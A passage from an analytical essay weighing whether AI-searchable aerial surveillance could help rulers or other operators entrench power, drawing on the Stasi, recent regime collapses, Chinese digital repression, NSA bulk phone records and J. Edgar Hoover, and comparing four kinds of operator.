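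The Stasi failed even though its officers knew many of the opposition's organizers by name and had informers in their groups. Hungary had opened its border to the West, so East Germans could leave, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops as it had in 1953. To stop the crowds protesting in Leipzig, the leaders there would have had to order a massacre and find men to carry it out.

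Other governments that closely watched their people have also fallen when their soldiers would not fight for them. In August 2024, Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled after the army's commanders decided not to fire on protesters. That December, President Bashar al-Assad of Syria, whose intelligence services had terrified people for decades, lost the country to rebels in eleven days because most of his soldiers stopped fighting.

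These cases show that surveillance does not guarantee a regime's survival, but it may still help a regime last longer. East Germany lasted 40 years, and might have fallen much sooner without the Stasi. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright studied 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, of which 37 collapsed, and found that the survivors had on average used more digital repression. The survivors may also have been richer or better organized, which would help them buy the technology and stay in power. Much of the best evidence comes from a single country, and *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparative studies.

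Who the opponents are also matters. Another political scientist, Milan Svolik, counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and ministers removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler therefore has more to fear from a few insiders than from a mass protest, and the insiders are also much easier to follow.

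### Who carries out the orders?

The most serious objection to the argument is that knowing about opponents doesn't stop them. People still have to make arrests, guard prisons and police the streets. In the Golden Shield system, when a person on a watch list books a ticket to take a complaint to Beijing, the software alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. Xu found that spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose after the system was introduced, whereas one would expect it to fall if software were replacing enforcers.

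The finding that police hired fewer people after buying AI seems to conflict with this. But the studies cover different periods, and hiring is only one part of a budget, so both findings may be right. Software could reduce the number of patrols and also find more people to prosecute. China still uses many people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how the government has merged digital technology with grassroots organizations, including the neighborhood workers who knock on doors.

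But not every punishment needs an officer. In June 2022, customers of several failing banks in the Chinese province of Henan tried to travel to its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest over their frozen deposits. Officials there turned the Covid health codes on the customers' phones red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. An investigation found that officials had done this to 1,317 people, and five officials were punished. By the end of 2018, Chinese ticket systems had also refused 17.5 million attempts by people on official blacklists to buy plane tickets. Many of those people had ignored court judgments.

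The Henan case supports both sides. A handful of officials stopped a protest from their desks, without having to arrest 1,317 people. But the customers could see that their codes had changed, the news spread, and a higher level of government punished those responsible. A small group at the top of the government would have had nobody above it to punish it.

Automated force would weaken the objection much further. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with very few soldiers, including 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981, when the rest of the army did not intervene. If drones and robots took over much of the military's work and obeyed one person, the refusals that ended Hasina's government could not happen. That would also make aerial search more dangerous, because software could find a person and send a machine after them without anyone else taking part.

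No country is close to having a system that could do this. Armed drones can kill a particular person, as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran did, but they cannot guard prisoners, search houses or keep a city of millions at work. To prevent such control, Forethought suggests several rules, including that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. It also raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. A ruler bent on keeping power would try to remove such rules, so they would work best if they were in place before anyone had such a system.

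### What planes add to phones and payments

Another objection is that governments already have better records. Phone records cover nights and the insides of buildings, payments show what people buy, and messages show what they think. Yet protests against Covid restrictions spread through Chinese cities in November 2022, even though China is one of the most closely monitored countries in the world. Police traced some of the participants through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

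Planes would add fairly little for a state that can read everyone's phone records. They would mainly be useful against people who take precautions. Someone who leaves their phone at home and pays in cash stays out of phone and payment records, but a plane could still track them. Software could search for such people by flagging tracks that leave a house while all the phones inside stay put. The search would also flag people who had gone for a walk without their phones, so it would be useful only with other evidence.

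Aerial surveillance makes a bigger difference to a group without access to those records. Phone companies can demand a warrant or go to court, but a group with its own aircraft doesn't have to ask anyone for the pictures. The technology would therefore be most useful to groups with the least other information, and these groups tend to have less power to act on what they learn.

In *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, Steven Feldstein writes that autocratic leaders now combine targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation to keep mass demonstrations from forming. An aerial record could help only with targeted surveillance.

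### If the software is wrong

Errors would mislead a ruler, but they would not necessarily make people less afraid. What deters someone is the difference between the risk of opposing the government and the risk of keeping quiet:

deterrence = P(punished | opposes) − P(punished | keeps quiet).

In the invented city above, the less accurate software flagged 6,534 people, only 540 of them organizers, so about 92 percent of the detainees were innocent. Yet an organizer had a 90 percent chance of detention and anyone else a 1 percent chance, so people still had a reason to keep quiet. Deterrence fails only when software flags innocent people at nearly the same rate as organizers. A tracker that kept losing people at busy junctions could come close to that.

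Errors would do more harm to the ruler's understanding. Detaining 5,994 innocent people gives their families a reason to join the opposition, and if the police report all 6,534 detainees as enemies, the ruler will believe that the opposition is nearly eleven times its real size. Underestimating the opposition may be more dangerous. The colonel who reassured Mielke was telling his superior what he wanted to hear. AI search could help by letting a ruler search the record directly instead of relying on nervous subordinates. But the record would show people's movements rather than their opinions, and in the summer of 1989 it would have shown most East Germans going to work as usual.

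### Four possible operators

The system's danger would depend on who runs it. The table applies the four questions about control to four kinds of operator, assuming each has planes over a city and software that searches the tracks reasonably well. The numbers of people are rough guesses.

| Operator | How few people could run it? | Who outside could stop it? | Would it outlast a change of office-holders? | Could those who know also act? |
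|---|---|---|---|---|
| City police | A few dozen, with flight crews | Judges, the council, the state, voters | The images might, the flights probably not | Yes, but courts review arrests |
| National security agency | A few dozen, sworn to secrecy | Courts and legislators, if they find out | Probably | Mostly through other agencies |
| Private operator | Perhaps a dozen | Customers, legislators, lawsuits | Yes, since voters don't choose the owners | Through customers, or by blackmail |
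| Authoritarian state | A few dozen, plus enforcers | Nobody, short of a coup or revolt | Yes, unless the regime falls | Yes |

**A city police force** could seriously harm individuals. A chief could identify a reporter's sources or find out whom a council member visits. But American police normally have to bring someone they arrest without a warrant before a judge within 48 hours, and mayors don't control the military. In Baltimore, the city ended the flights itself and then lost a lawsuit over them. An abusive department might influence a local election, but to stay in control it would also need to keep the state and federal governments from intervening.

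**A national security agency** comes closer. After 2001 the US National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and by 2013 only 22 people at the agency could approve a search of those records. The program continued under presidents of both parties. Outsiders could hardly challenge the agency's work in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over a related wiretapping program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the phone program that June, and Congress ended it in 2015.

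J. Edgar Hoover is the best American example of lasting power gained from files. He ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, under eight presidents, some of whom wanted to dismiss him but feared what he knew. His agents used wiretaps and informers to collect compromising details that aerial images lack. He could have used an archive of people's movements to decide where to put microphones. But he could not choose the president or command the army, and Congress later limited FBI directors to ten years in office. Such an agency would be much more dangerous if the head of state personally controlled it and used it together with the police and the military.

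**A private operator** needs the fewest people and keeps its images the longest. PSS still had its 2016 images four years later. No election can remove a company's owner, but the owner has no power to arrest anyone, so most of the harm would come from selling the data or using it for blackmail. A company could also use the data to protect its own business, for instance by following council members who were about to vote on its contract. This could give it a good deal of influence, but it would still depend on customers, courts and aviation authorities that it did not control, unless the person running it also held high office.

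**An authoritarian state** does badly on every question even without aerial surveillance. It already has police who obey, courts that don't interfere and, usually, access to phone records. Aerial search would help its ruler most in watching insiders, who remove two-thirds of the dictators who fall. If tracing an hour of travel takes two hours of labor, following 500 generals, ministers and security officials who each travel for an hour a day would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 full-time trackers. All of the trackers would know that the ruler distrusted the generals, and some might tell a general. With software, two or three trusted people could do the same work.

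Such a system could make coups harder to plan, though conspirators could still meet indoors at places they had other reasons to visit, such as headquarters. It would do much less to prevent a collapse like the one that ended Assad's rule, when soldiers all over the country went home.
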